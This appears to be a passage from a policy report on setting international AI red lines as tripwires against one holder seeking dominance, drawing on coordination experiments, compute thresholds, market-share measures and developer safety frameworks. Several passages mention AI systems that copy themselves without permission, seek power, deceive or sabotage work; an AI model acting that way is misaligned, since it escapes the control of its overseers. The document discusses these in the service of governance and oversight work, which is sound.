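In Schelling's puzzles, neither person cared where they met, as long as both chose the same place. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) tested what happens when people care slightly. In one scenario, described in the paper's *Web Appendix*, two people in Chicago could go to the Sears Tower, then the city's most famous building, or to the AT&T Building across the street. In one version, each would get $100 if they chose the same building. In the other, meeting at the Sears Tower would pay one person $100 and the other $110, and meeting at the AT&T Building would reverse the amounts. In either version, they would get nothing if they chose different buildings.

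They also had students play for real money with the labels X and Y, where X is the more obvious choice. Van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, repeated these games with 142 students in Germany. The table shows how often two randomly paired players would choose the same label. The first column gives the two players' payoffs, in dollars for the original study and in units of 0.40 euros for the repeat.

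| If both choose X / if both choose Y | Crawford and colleagues | Van Elten and Penczynski |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 / 5 and 5 | 64% | 93% |
| 5 and 5.1 / 5.1 and 5 | 38% | 49% |
| 5 and 6 / 6 and 5 | 46% | 49% |
| 5 and 10 / 10 and 5 | 47% | 50% |

Even a 2 percent difference in payoff removed all the benefit of an obvious label, so two people matched no more often than if they had tossed coins, which is half the time. Larger differences did not make them match less often.

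In the German experiment, players worked in pairs and wrote to their partners to argue for a choice, so the messages recorded their reasoning. Among messages about what the other side would do, 48 of 56 started from the label X when the payoffs were equal, but only 9 of 92 did when the payoffs differed by 0.1. In most of the remaining 83, players assumed that people are drawn to their own higher payoff and then tried to work out who would give way. One student suggested taking the worse option and hoped the other side would not think of doing the same.

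That student was right to worry, because two players who both yield fail to match, as do two who both insist on their own favorite. If a share *a* of the players on each side insist, the chance that a pair matches, with one insisting and the other yielding, is 2*a*(1 − *a*), which is never above one half.

Another of these games offered three slices of a pie, one of which stood out by its position and color. When every slice paid both players $5, the original study found a matching rate of 89 percent. When the two plainer slices paid both players $6, the rate fell to 35 percent, even though the players still had no conflict of interest. Two players who pick at random between the plainer slices get $3 each on average, while they would get $5 each if both chose the distinctive one. Governments could make the same mistake by passing over a crude but obvious line because each of two subtler ones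 looks a little better. The German repeat gives reason for caution, since its matching rate with equal payoffs was only 44 percent. It had added a symbol to each slice, and many players chose the one with the dollar sign.

Holders are likely to disagree about lines by more than 2 percent. A government whose companies own few chips but make efficient models will favor a limit on chips, while one whose companies own many chips will probably favor a limit on market share or test scores. Each government would still prefer the other's line to having no line.

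Suppose a joint response needs at least six of ten holders to act on the same sign, and each holder picks a sign at random. With two signs to choose from, six or more agree about 75 percent of the time, since only an even split fails. With three signs the chance is 23 percent, and with five it is 3 percent. If those who agree must include both the United States and China, the chance with two signs falls to 32 percent.

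Governments can talk to each other before they choose, which the players on opposite sides could not do, so they can bargain over whose line to adopt instead of guessing. Schelling thought mediators were useful at this stage, mainly because both sides can see the mediator's proposal and have no other, and less because the proposal is fair. The parties can also trade. A few of the German students suggested giving each side the higher payoff in turn, and governments could give one party the chip limit it wants and another the inspection rules it wants. The economist Robert Sugden told the American Economic Association that the superpowers may have made a similar trade without discussing it. The United States stood by when Soviet troops invaded Hungary in 1956, and the Soviet Union backed down over Cuba in 1962, as if each had accepted the other's dominance in its own region.

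### Thresholds that carry their own penalty

The best evidence that a known line helps groups cooperate comes from research on climate change. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied groups whose members could each pay to help prevent a disaster that would hit all of them if the group paid too little. A simple example shows why it matters whether members know how much is enough.

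Suppose ten countries will each lose $30 unless together they put 100 tokens, at $1 each, into a common pot. If the other nine have put in 90 tokens in total, the tenth will pay $10 to avoid losing $30. Now suppose the required number is equally likely to be any number from 51 to 150. One more token costs $1 and lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth only 30 cents to the country that buys it. Each country therefore does best to pay nothing, even though the token is worth $3 to all ten together.

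If the required number could be any of *k* numbers, a token is worth $30/*k* to the country that buys it. That is more than a dollar only when *k* is below 30, so cooperation should hold until uncertainty reaches that point and then collapse. Uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't have this effect. If the disaster might cost each country $20 or $40 with equal probability, it still costs $30 on average, and the tenth country still pays.

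The laboratory results fit this reasoning. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* found that groups who knew the threshold were virtually certain to avoid the disaster, even if they didn't know how bad it would be. When groups didn't know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed. A second paper by Barrett and Dannenberg, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), varied the amount of uncertainty and found that behavior changed sharply around the predicted dividing line.

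An uncertain threshold is still better than none, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews several such experiments. Uncertainty also seems to affect whether people keep their word. Players who knew the threshold proposed, pledged and paid closely matching amounts, while those who were unsure of it pledged less than they had proposed and then paid less than they had pledged.

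A tripwire needs more than an exact number. In these experiments the disaster follows automatically, so a group that falls one token short loses its money without anyone having to decide to take it. If an aspirant reaches 31 percent of the world's chips when the declared limit is 30, nothing happens unless the other holders act. They know the limit, but they don't know the share at which the aspirant becomes unstoppable, which might be 25 percent or 60. Those who suspect it is 60 will be tempted to let the first crossing pass.

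The number of holders needed for the response matches the experiments more closely, because a boycott with too few members fails automatically. The six-member pact described earlier could not spare anyone, so each member is in the position of the tenth country. If the number needed might be anything from three to nine, each member can hope that the others are enough, or fear that even all of them are too few. An agreement might therefore gain more from establishing how many participants it needs than from refining its limit on chips, though the number of participants may be just as hard to work out.

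### Precise rules and vague standards

A speed limit of 65 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving too fast for the conditions is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) defines the difference by timing, since lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts and a court decides what a standard required after someone has acted. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 2012) also stresses that how detailed a law should be is a separate question. "No holder may control more than 30 percent of advanced chips" is a simple rule. The same limit with forty pages defining "control" is a complex rule, which would be harder to evade but harder to remember and recognize in a crisis.

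Rules take more work to write than standards, because someone has to decide in advance what counts as too much. That work pays off if the rule will apply often, as a speed limit does. A bid for AI dominance might happen only once, so a standard seems to take less work overall. All simple rules also catch some harmless conduct and miss some dangerous conduct, and standards have less of this problem. For example, a 30 percent limit on share of chips would apply to a holder that used its chips to forecast the weather, but not to one that did something alarming with 20 percent.

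Ten governments cannot act on a standard such as "no holder may acquire undue power" until they agree on what it means, and they could easily disagree in the week they need to act together. Courts can settle what a standard means for drivers, but no court can do this for the United States and China, so a standard would work as a tripwire only if the parties had agreed in advance whose ruling to follow.

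Some governments may want a vague line anyway, because an aspirant can safely go right up to an exact line, while a cautious one will keep well back from a line it can't locate. Vague wording also helps governments sign a text when they disagree about the details. It saves them from embarrassment if they later choose not to respond, which is a good reason to be suspicious of it. The experiments on thresholds also suggest that vagueness would harm the responders at least as much as it would reduce the aspirant's confidence.

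Ambiguity is better placed in the response than in the line. The United States has long avoided saying whether it would fight to defend Taiwan, though an invasion would be easy to recognize. Holders could similarly publish an exact limit and a date by which they will meet, without telling the aspirant how severe their response would be. But a member that doesn't know what it will be asked to do may trust the others less.

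### Four existing lines

In March 2024, scientists and policy experts met in Beijing for the second International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS). The organizers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, among those calling for red lines. The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 signatories, including a former Chinese vice foreign minister and British government officials. Their five red lines cover AI systems that copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, help develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or deceive.

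The first part of that list comes closest to "no gas", since a system either has copied itself without permission or has not. Much of the rest uses words of degree. According to Silicon UK, systems should not "unduly" increase their own power, "substantially" increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out cyberattacks that cause "serious" financial losses. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* makes developers responsible for showing that their systems won't cross the lines. That makes sense for safety testing, but it doesn't establish when other governments should act. The line on power also concerns what an AI system does for itself, so a company that ordered an obedient system to help it overtake every rival might not violate it.

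The Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in September 2025, with around 200 prominent people as initial signatories. Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines* notes that the declaration does not specify which lines to set but suggests some, such as bans on designing bioweapons and on mass surveillance. It asks governments to agree on lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have done so. A call for an agreement gives holders a subject to discuss and a deadline, but it does not give them an event to watch for.

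The United States and China reached an understanding on military AI in November 2026. According to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, quoted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026), both leaders agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this. It helps that the line came from the two governments that matter most and that "no decisions without a human" resembles "no gas". Without a text, though, nobody can say whether a soldier who approves one of a machine's targets every three seconds counts as involved. Violations would also be very hard for other governments to observe, and an aspirant could keep humans in charge of every weapon while it took over the market for everything else.

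Only the United States has set the last line. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that officials would not disclose how the framework works. Companies that deal with the government may know what is expected of them, but a ministry in Paris or Beijing does not. The framework also tests models before release without assessing whether their owner is gaining power over other holders.

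| | Public text | Who stands behind it | Recognizable event | Covers one holder's bid for dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | Yes | Individual experts | Self-copying, perhaps | Only if the AI seeks power itself |
| Global Call | Yes | Individuals and organizations | None chosen | No |
| US-China understanding | No | Two governments | Simple to state, hard to observe | No |
| US testing framework | No | One government | Unknown to outsiders | No evidence that it does |

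None of these could serve as a tripwire against an aspirant today. The Beijing statement is the best candidate for a common reference, since anyone can read it and people from several of the most important countries signed it. Schelling's work gives some reason to take even an unofficial proposal seriously. He imagined two parachutists, one of whom remarks before the plane fails that if he ever had to find somebody on the ground, he would head for the highest hill. The other never agrees, but both will go to the hill because it is the only proposal either has heard. The Beijing signatories have made a proposal of this kind about AI systems that copy themselves. No proposal that everyone has heard of yet covers a bid for dominance by the owners of obedient AI systems.

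## Compute and market share as triggers

Governments already measure two quantities that might be used to set the missing red line. One is the compute used to train a model, which appears in AI laws, and the other is a firm's share of a market, which competition authorities track. Market share is closer to what the other holders fear, because it describes one holder's position among its rivals rather than a single model.

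### Counting a training run

A language model contains a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training it reads text in small pieces, called tokens, and predicts each one in turn. To make a prediction, the computer uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. That gives a standard estimate:

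training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the figure in Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*. That is nearly four times the EU's line of 10^25 and 38 percent of the 10^26 line in the California and New York laws. Meta could have passed the higher line by training a model of the same size on just over 41 trillion tokens.

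Outsiders can do this calculation only when the developer publishes both numbers. When it doesn't, Epoch AI estimates compute from the number of chips and how long they ran, or from the model's scores on standard tests. For the test-score method, researchers fit a curve relating compute to scores for models whose compute they know, then use it to estimate the unknown model's compute. When they checked this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times too high.

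If an estimate of 6 × 10^25 has an average error, the true figure could be anywhere from 2.7 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26, so an outsider couldn't tell whether the model had crossed California's line. The method doesn't work at all for reasoning models, which use extra compute while answering. In practice, a compute line depends on the developer's own count or on inspectors who can check it.

### What three laws require at the line

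Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose a systemic risk. That threshold was unchanged as of July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 51*). The developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Early notice is feasible because developers allocate compute well before they start a large training run (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*). The developer must then test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. It can also contest the classification by showing that the model's abilities don't justify it (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

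California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), has two tiers. Developers of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a short report when releasing it and must tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures somebody. Those developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of any risk assessments of the models they use internally.

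The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same two tiers as California's law and most of the same duties. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the Act's shorter deadline for reporting incidents as a marked departure from the California law. New York also requires large developers to file a statement naming their main owners.

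| | EU | California | New York (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Notice that a model is over the line | To the AI Office, within two weeks | None until release | None until release, but large developers must register |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Must training stop at the line? | No | No | No |

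These laws require developers to do paperwork and testing, but they don't require anyone else to respond. They also do little to create common knowledge. The EU's act directs the Commission to keep a public list of systemic-risk models, but in both American states the summaries about internal use are confidential and exempt from public-records requests, so a ministry in Paris or Seoul would not see them.

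### Compute as a proxy for power

Heim and Koessler (2024) argued for these lines in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calling compute the best tool then available for finding potentially risky models and deciding which ones deserve a closer look. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and compute is easier to quantify than data or talent. They did not think compute was enough on its own and suggested studying how to combine it with capability tests or the number of users. They also had hopes for "effective compute", which adjusts the count for better algorithms. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, agree that lawmakers rely on compute mainly because it lets them identify systems of concern easily, if imperfectly.

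Sara Hooker argued against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a passage in which Hooker calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and hard-coded thresholds shortsighted. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability, so models below a fixed threshold become more capable over time.

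The two sides disagree only a little about inspections. If a filter flags a harmless model, an inspector spends some time on it and can then clear it, whereas a tripwire that flags the same model could start a boycott or worse. Heim and Koessler defend compute only as a filter, so even if they are right, their argument doesn't support using compute to trigger a joint response.

Events since 2024 have mostly supported Hooker's position. The biggest change is in inference, which means running a model after it has been trained. Inference takes only about two operations per parameter per token, so a 1,000-token answer from Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8 × 10^14 operations. If the user lets the model write 10 million tokens of reasoning and trial answers instead, the answer takes 10,000 times as much compute and may be far better, but the training count stays at 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

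Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that extra inference could make a model below the training-compute threshold as powerful as models above it. He points to test results that kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. But a model of GPT-4's level might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase unless engineers first did substantial research on how to use it. Counting inference as well as training would be awkward, because the same downloaded model could be over the threshold in one ministry and under it in another, depending on how each used it. Ord suggests that a second, lower training threshold for some systems might make the approach workable.

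Inference has also become more plentiful. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging consensus that training thresholds are still useful for a first screening but aren't sufficient on their own. It sorts possible controls on inference into monitoring, verification and enforcement.

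Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, also weakens the proxy. If a developer trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, many of them written by a rival's best system, the run takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a fifth of the EU's line. That figure excludes all the compute that went into the rival's system. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters reported that an unnamed American official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. An earlier New York State Senate bill covered some distilled models regardless of how much compute they had used, but the final law dropped that provision.

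A developer can also adapt a finished model to a new task by fine-tuning it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that this typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training. California and New York count fine-tuning toward a model's total compute, but such a small addition will rarely push a model over the threshold.

Fixed compute thresholds also catch more models every year. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25, with another 22 that it could not rule out. It gave estimates above 10^26 for only two of them, xAI's Grok-3 and, much more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would be above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and that the number added would grow each year.

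That many crossings would give a regulator more files to read, but they would make a tripwire useless, because governments that had watched 80 models cross the line without incident would be unlikely to start a boycott over the next one. The line could instead rise as training runs grow, for example by forbidding any run ten times larger than the largest one a rival has disclosed. That would at least identify a holder that was pulling ahead, though it would require honest disclosures from everyone.

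### From one training run to a whole fleet

A single training run also takes only a small part of the computing that a large holder of chips can do in a year. On the assumptions used earlier, 10^26 operations take about 69 million hours on one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. (A chip that performs 2.3 times as many operations as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100s.) If OpenAI had used all of them for one run, it would have passed 10^26 operations in about 40 hours. Its power depends more on what else it can do with those chips during the rest of the year than on that one run.

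The table compares the five developers in that study with the world total, which The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January. The shares are rough and probably a little too high, because the 15 million total was a minimum.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | Approximate share of world total | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
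| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 12% | 8–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 11% | 7–17% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 8% | 6–11% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 7% | 4–11% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 4% | 4–5% |

Together these developers used about 40 percent of the total, which is consistent with Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The rest runs other workloads, including advertising systems, search features and other companies' software.

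The ranking changes if companies are ranked by the compute they own. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google first, with around 25 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022, but much of that serves Google's cloud customers and other products. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

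Google would therefore exceed a 20 percent limit if it applied to chips owned, but no company would if it applied to chips used. Counting use makes sense because a developer that rents chips can train a dangerous system without owning any. Counting ownership also makes sense, because a developer that owns its data centers is harder to stop than one that rents, whose providers can close its account. An agreement could set separate limits for chips owned and chips used, though two limits would be harder to remember.

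### What outsiders can see

Most estimates of chip ownership start with sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds up the revenue that Nvidia and other chip sellers report, then divides the chips among buyers using company statements, analysts' figures and news of large purchases. Sellers record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. The chips can take weeks or months more to reach a data center and start running. Some data centers have several owners, so analysts have to decide which owner to count the chips under.

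Compute use is harder to estimate than ownership because cloud companies seldom say who rents what. In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), Epoch AI infers it largely from electric power and spending, and acknowledges some guesswork. Of the five developers, only OpenAI has directly disclosed its capacity over time. That capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

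To estimate the number of chips from the power they use, an analyst has to know the type of chip. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data center draws roughly twice as much as the chips inside it, so 1.9 gigawatts could run about 1.36 million H100s. The estimate of 1.74 million is higher, presumably because newer chips do more work per watt. An inspector who could measure the electricity use but not see the chips would be uncertain by at least the difference between these two figures.

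Satellite images show when a data center goes up, and the cooling equipment on the roof gives an idea of how much power it can use. The images don't show who is renting the machines inside, or whether those machines are training a model or running one for customers. Epoch AI's survey of large data centers covers only a minority of the world's AI compute.

The biggest gap in the data is China, and a red line would have to apply to both superpowers. The study of use began with American developers only, and the ownership figures leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI has found signs of smuggling in trade records. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Such a difference can show that chips are moving, but not who ended up with them.

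The uncertainty is large even for American companies. If the limit were 15 percent of the world's compute in use, outsiders could not say whether Google DeepMind was over it, because its estimated share ranges from 7 to 17 percent. A share measured at the end of one year may also be badly wrong by the following autumn. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to about 2 million H100s, more than any of the five developers had been using nine months earlier.

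Outsiders can therefore tell roughly who the largest holders are, and would probably notice if one of them acquired half the world's chips. But they can't enforce a 30 percent threshold to within a point or two without audited counts from the holders.

### Measures from competition law

Competition authorities have long had to decide when a firm has too much of its market. They usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. Squaring gives the large firms most of the weight. If four firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred firms with 1 percent each score 100.

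The merger guidelines that the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission issued in 2023 use the index as a trigger. A merger is presumed illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30 percent of the market. The companies can try to rebut the presumption. If the two smaller firms in the example merged, the new firm would have 30 percent of the market and the index would rise by 400 to 3,400. The merger would be presumed illegal, though the new firm would be no larger than the second-biggest firm.

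The index would make a poor tripwire because it describes the whole market, not the leader. A firm with 52 percent that faces eight rivals with 6 percent each gives an index of 2,992, almost the same as in the four-firm example, but that firm is far closer to dominance than the leader in that example. The merger presumptions also apply only when firms combine. If the 40 percent firm grew to 60 percent by building data centers and winning customers, it would trigger neither presumption.

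The index also depends on how the market is defined, which an aspirant's lawyers could dispute. If the five developers in the earlier table are the whole market, and their shares are measured by compute in use, the index is about 2,200, which is above the American line. Measured against all the world's AI compute, the same five contribute only about 370 points, and the total could be well below the line if the remaining users are small.

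The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 comes closer to what a tripwire needs, since a company can cross its lines simply by being large. The act presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it meets three tests:

- It has had annual sales in the EU of at least €7.5 billion in each of the past three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the past year, and it offers the same service in at least three member states.
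- The service, which must be of a listed kind such as search or cloud computing, has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU.
- It has had that many users in each of the past three years.

The company has to report itself within two months of meeting the tests. The Commission then has 45 working days to designate it, though the company can argue that it isn't really a gatekeeper. Once designated, the company has six months to comply with duties such as not favoring its own products in search rankings. Self-reporting and a fixed date for the ruling would suit a tripwire well, but the process is too slow. About ten months can pass between the day the company meets the tests and the day it has to change anything, and it must already have had three years of large user numbers. In October 2026, Epoch AI found open-weight models only six to seven months behind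 closed ones in cyber capabilities, so ten months is a long time for an aspirant to keep growing.

### Power that never reaches the market

Sales and user numbers measure only what a company provides to others, and an aspirant might prefer to keep its best models for itself. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI already hold models far more powerful than the ones they offer to the public, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

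The firm with 40 percent of the market in the earlier example might use half of its chips for customers and half for research, roughly as OpenAI did in 2025. Suppose it then moves half of the customers' chips to research and sells half as much as before. If its rivals' sales don't change, its market share falls from 40 to 25 percent, and the concentration index drops from 3,000 to about 2,800. A regulator watching the market would conclude that the leader was in decline, even though its research compute had risen by half.

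A developer that leaves the market and moves its chips to research still holds the same share of the world's chips, so a limit based on chips would still reflect its size. That is the best argument for counting chips instead of customers. But the count wouldn't show the move to research, and it would miss a developer that got much more out of an ordinary number of chips, for example through better algorithms.

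The compute laws reveal little about models that companies keep internal. In California and New York, a developer has to publish its report on a model only when it makes the model available to others. The company's confidential summary for the state may mention an internal model, but the motive for withholding it would still be unclear. The employees in Axios's report worried that the models were too dangerous to release, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is withholding a model out of caution or to get ahead.

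### Whether states respond to a large share

History offers some evidence on whether the other holders would act if every holder published an honest count and one passed the agreed share. The political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson tested whether great powers have allied against the strongest among them, beginning with a 2005 article, *Hegemonic Threats and Great-Power Balancing in Europe, 1495–1999*. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson, 2007) summarizes their earlier findings. In Europe, great powers systematically opposed land powers that came close to dominating the continent, but they did not do so when the leading land power was weaker. They also did not oppose sea powers that posed a comparable threat of dominance in the wider world.

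The pattern on land looks rather like a threshold, since being the strongest was not enough to bring the others together. If holders of AI behave the same way, a limit set just above the current leader's share would probably draw little response, and a higher limit would have a better chance of drawing one.

At sea, a larger share had the opposite effect. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) examined five centuries of alliances and found that when power in the global system was more concentrated, coalitions against the leader were fewer and smaller. States allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and in larger groups. Levy and Thompson argue that sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers. A trading state therefore had less reason to fear invasion by the strongest navy than by the strongest army,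 and could find the naval power a useful partner.

A company that sells AI services around the world resembles a sea power in this respect. Governments that depend on its models may want better terms from it, and its friendship becomes more valuable as its lead grows. This gives them the same reason not to resist that Weingast's favored group has. A government that used its AI systems to break into its neighbors' power grids would look more like an army on the border. Two holders with the same share of chips could therefore provoke very different responses, depending on what others expected them to do with it.

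The comparison is loose, and Levy and Thompson warn that their results probably don't generalize to other systems of states, let alone to companies. Great powers also mostly chose sides as each crisis came, without first agreeing on a share of the world's warships that would trigger a joint response. Their record is therefore better evidence of the effect of a large share alone than of its effect once the other holders have publicly promised to respond.

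## Capability thresholds as triggers

Compute and market share measure a holder's size but are weak evidence of what its best models can do, especially models it never sells. Testing the models is more direct. Several AI developers already do this under policies they wrote themselves, in which a model's abilities determine what precautions the developer must take.

### If-then commitments

Karnofsky (2024) explains the reasoning behind these policies at length in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a named ability, and to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the first companies to adopt it.

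The main example is a model that could coach somebody through making a chemical or biological weapon. Karnofsky imagines a malicious person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. If the model would give them a substantial chance of success, perhaps more than 10 percent, the developer may release it only in a form that reliably withholds such advice from determined users. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. If the developer can't do both, it should neither release the model nor keep it.

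Such a promise can appeal to people who disagree about the future. Those who expect the ability soon will expect safeguards soon, while those who doubt it will ever arrive expect to pay for little more than some tests. Holders could use this in negotiating a tripwire, since a government that thinks AI dominance is a fantasy gives up little by promising to respond to it. (It may not prepare very seriously either.)

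Karnofsky calls the dangerous ability a "tripwire", but it triggers a response only from the developer that built the model, whereas a tripwire against an aspirant has to trigger one from everyone else. The difference matters most when a careless developer races ahead, because Karnofsky suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause. The clause would let a developer abandon its promises if a rival that had made none was close to building a more capable model. An aspirant could therefore release the other developers from their commitments by making none itself and getting close to such a model.

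### From a named ability to a decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a current safety framework, covers help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems that could sabotage important work, and automated research. Automated research matters most for a bid for dominance because it could turn a short lead into a long one.

Anthropic will consider that threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic would measure the doubling against the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and against the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.

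Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubled progress would therefore be an 81-fold (9 × 9) gain in one year. Doubling the researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this.

The developer then needs evidence of whether the model has the ability, which is often impossible to test directly. In Karnofsky's ideal test for weapons advice, researchers would give novices a laboratory and the model, then count how many made and released a weapon. Researchers could instead have the novices work with a harmless substitute, or have a human expert play the AI to find out where advice helps most. The easiest option is to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, as most tests in 2024 did.

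Tests can also underestimate a model's abilities, because someone may later get better results from it with different prompts, more tools or further training. Karnofsky therefore recommends a margin for error, so that safeguards begin when tests suggest the ability is near. Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold margin in effective compute. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one area were not designed to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not confidently predict such margins.

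Even an accurate margin gives less time when progress speeds up, which is when the developer and everyone else would most need it. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a sixfold margin lasts about ten months. If it grows 81-fold a year, the same margin lasts about five months.

The table shows who makes the judgments for Anthropic's threshold on automated research.

| Step | What it involves | Who judges |
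|---|---|---|
| Naming the ability | Replacing the research staff, or doubling the pace of progress | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes; the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Gathering evidence | Tests, trends and other evidence, set out in a risk report every three to six months | Anthropic's own experts |
| Allowing for error | Counting a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes | No separate judge |
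| Deciding | Whether the evidence is adequate and work should continue | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and trust must also approve if the case leans heavily on the risks that rivals already create |
| Checking the decision | Published comments on the reasoning and redactions | An outside reviewer, whom Anthropic selects with the trust's approval |

Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a report covers models past this threshold and omits information a reader would need to assess the risk. The policy gives the reviewer no veto.

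Once past the threshold, Anthropic plans to attempt unusually ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, check its models for dangerous tendencies and publish its findings. It also recommends tougher measures for the whole industry, but won't promise to follow them unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the plans as commitments to pursue published goals, which Anthropic can change.

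Anthropic has made one promise that could restrain a leader. If it has built or is about to build a model past this threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Other holders would want every leader to make a promise like this, but they could not rely on it to stop an aspirant, because the aspirant would decide for itself whether it was ahead and whether the danger was contained.

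### When tests stop helping

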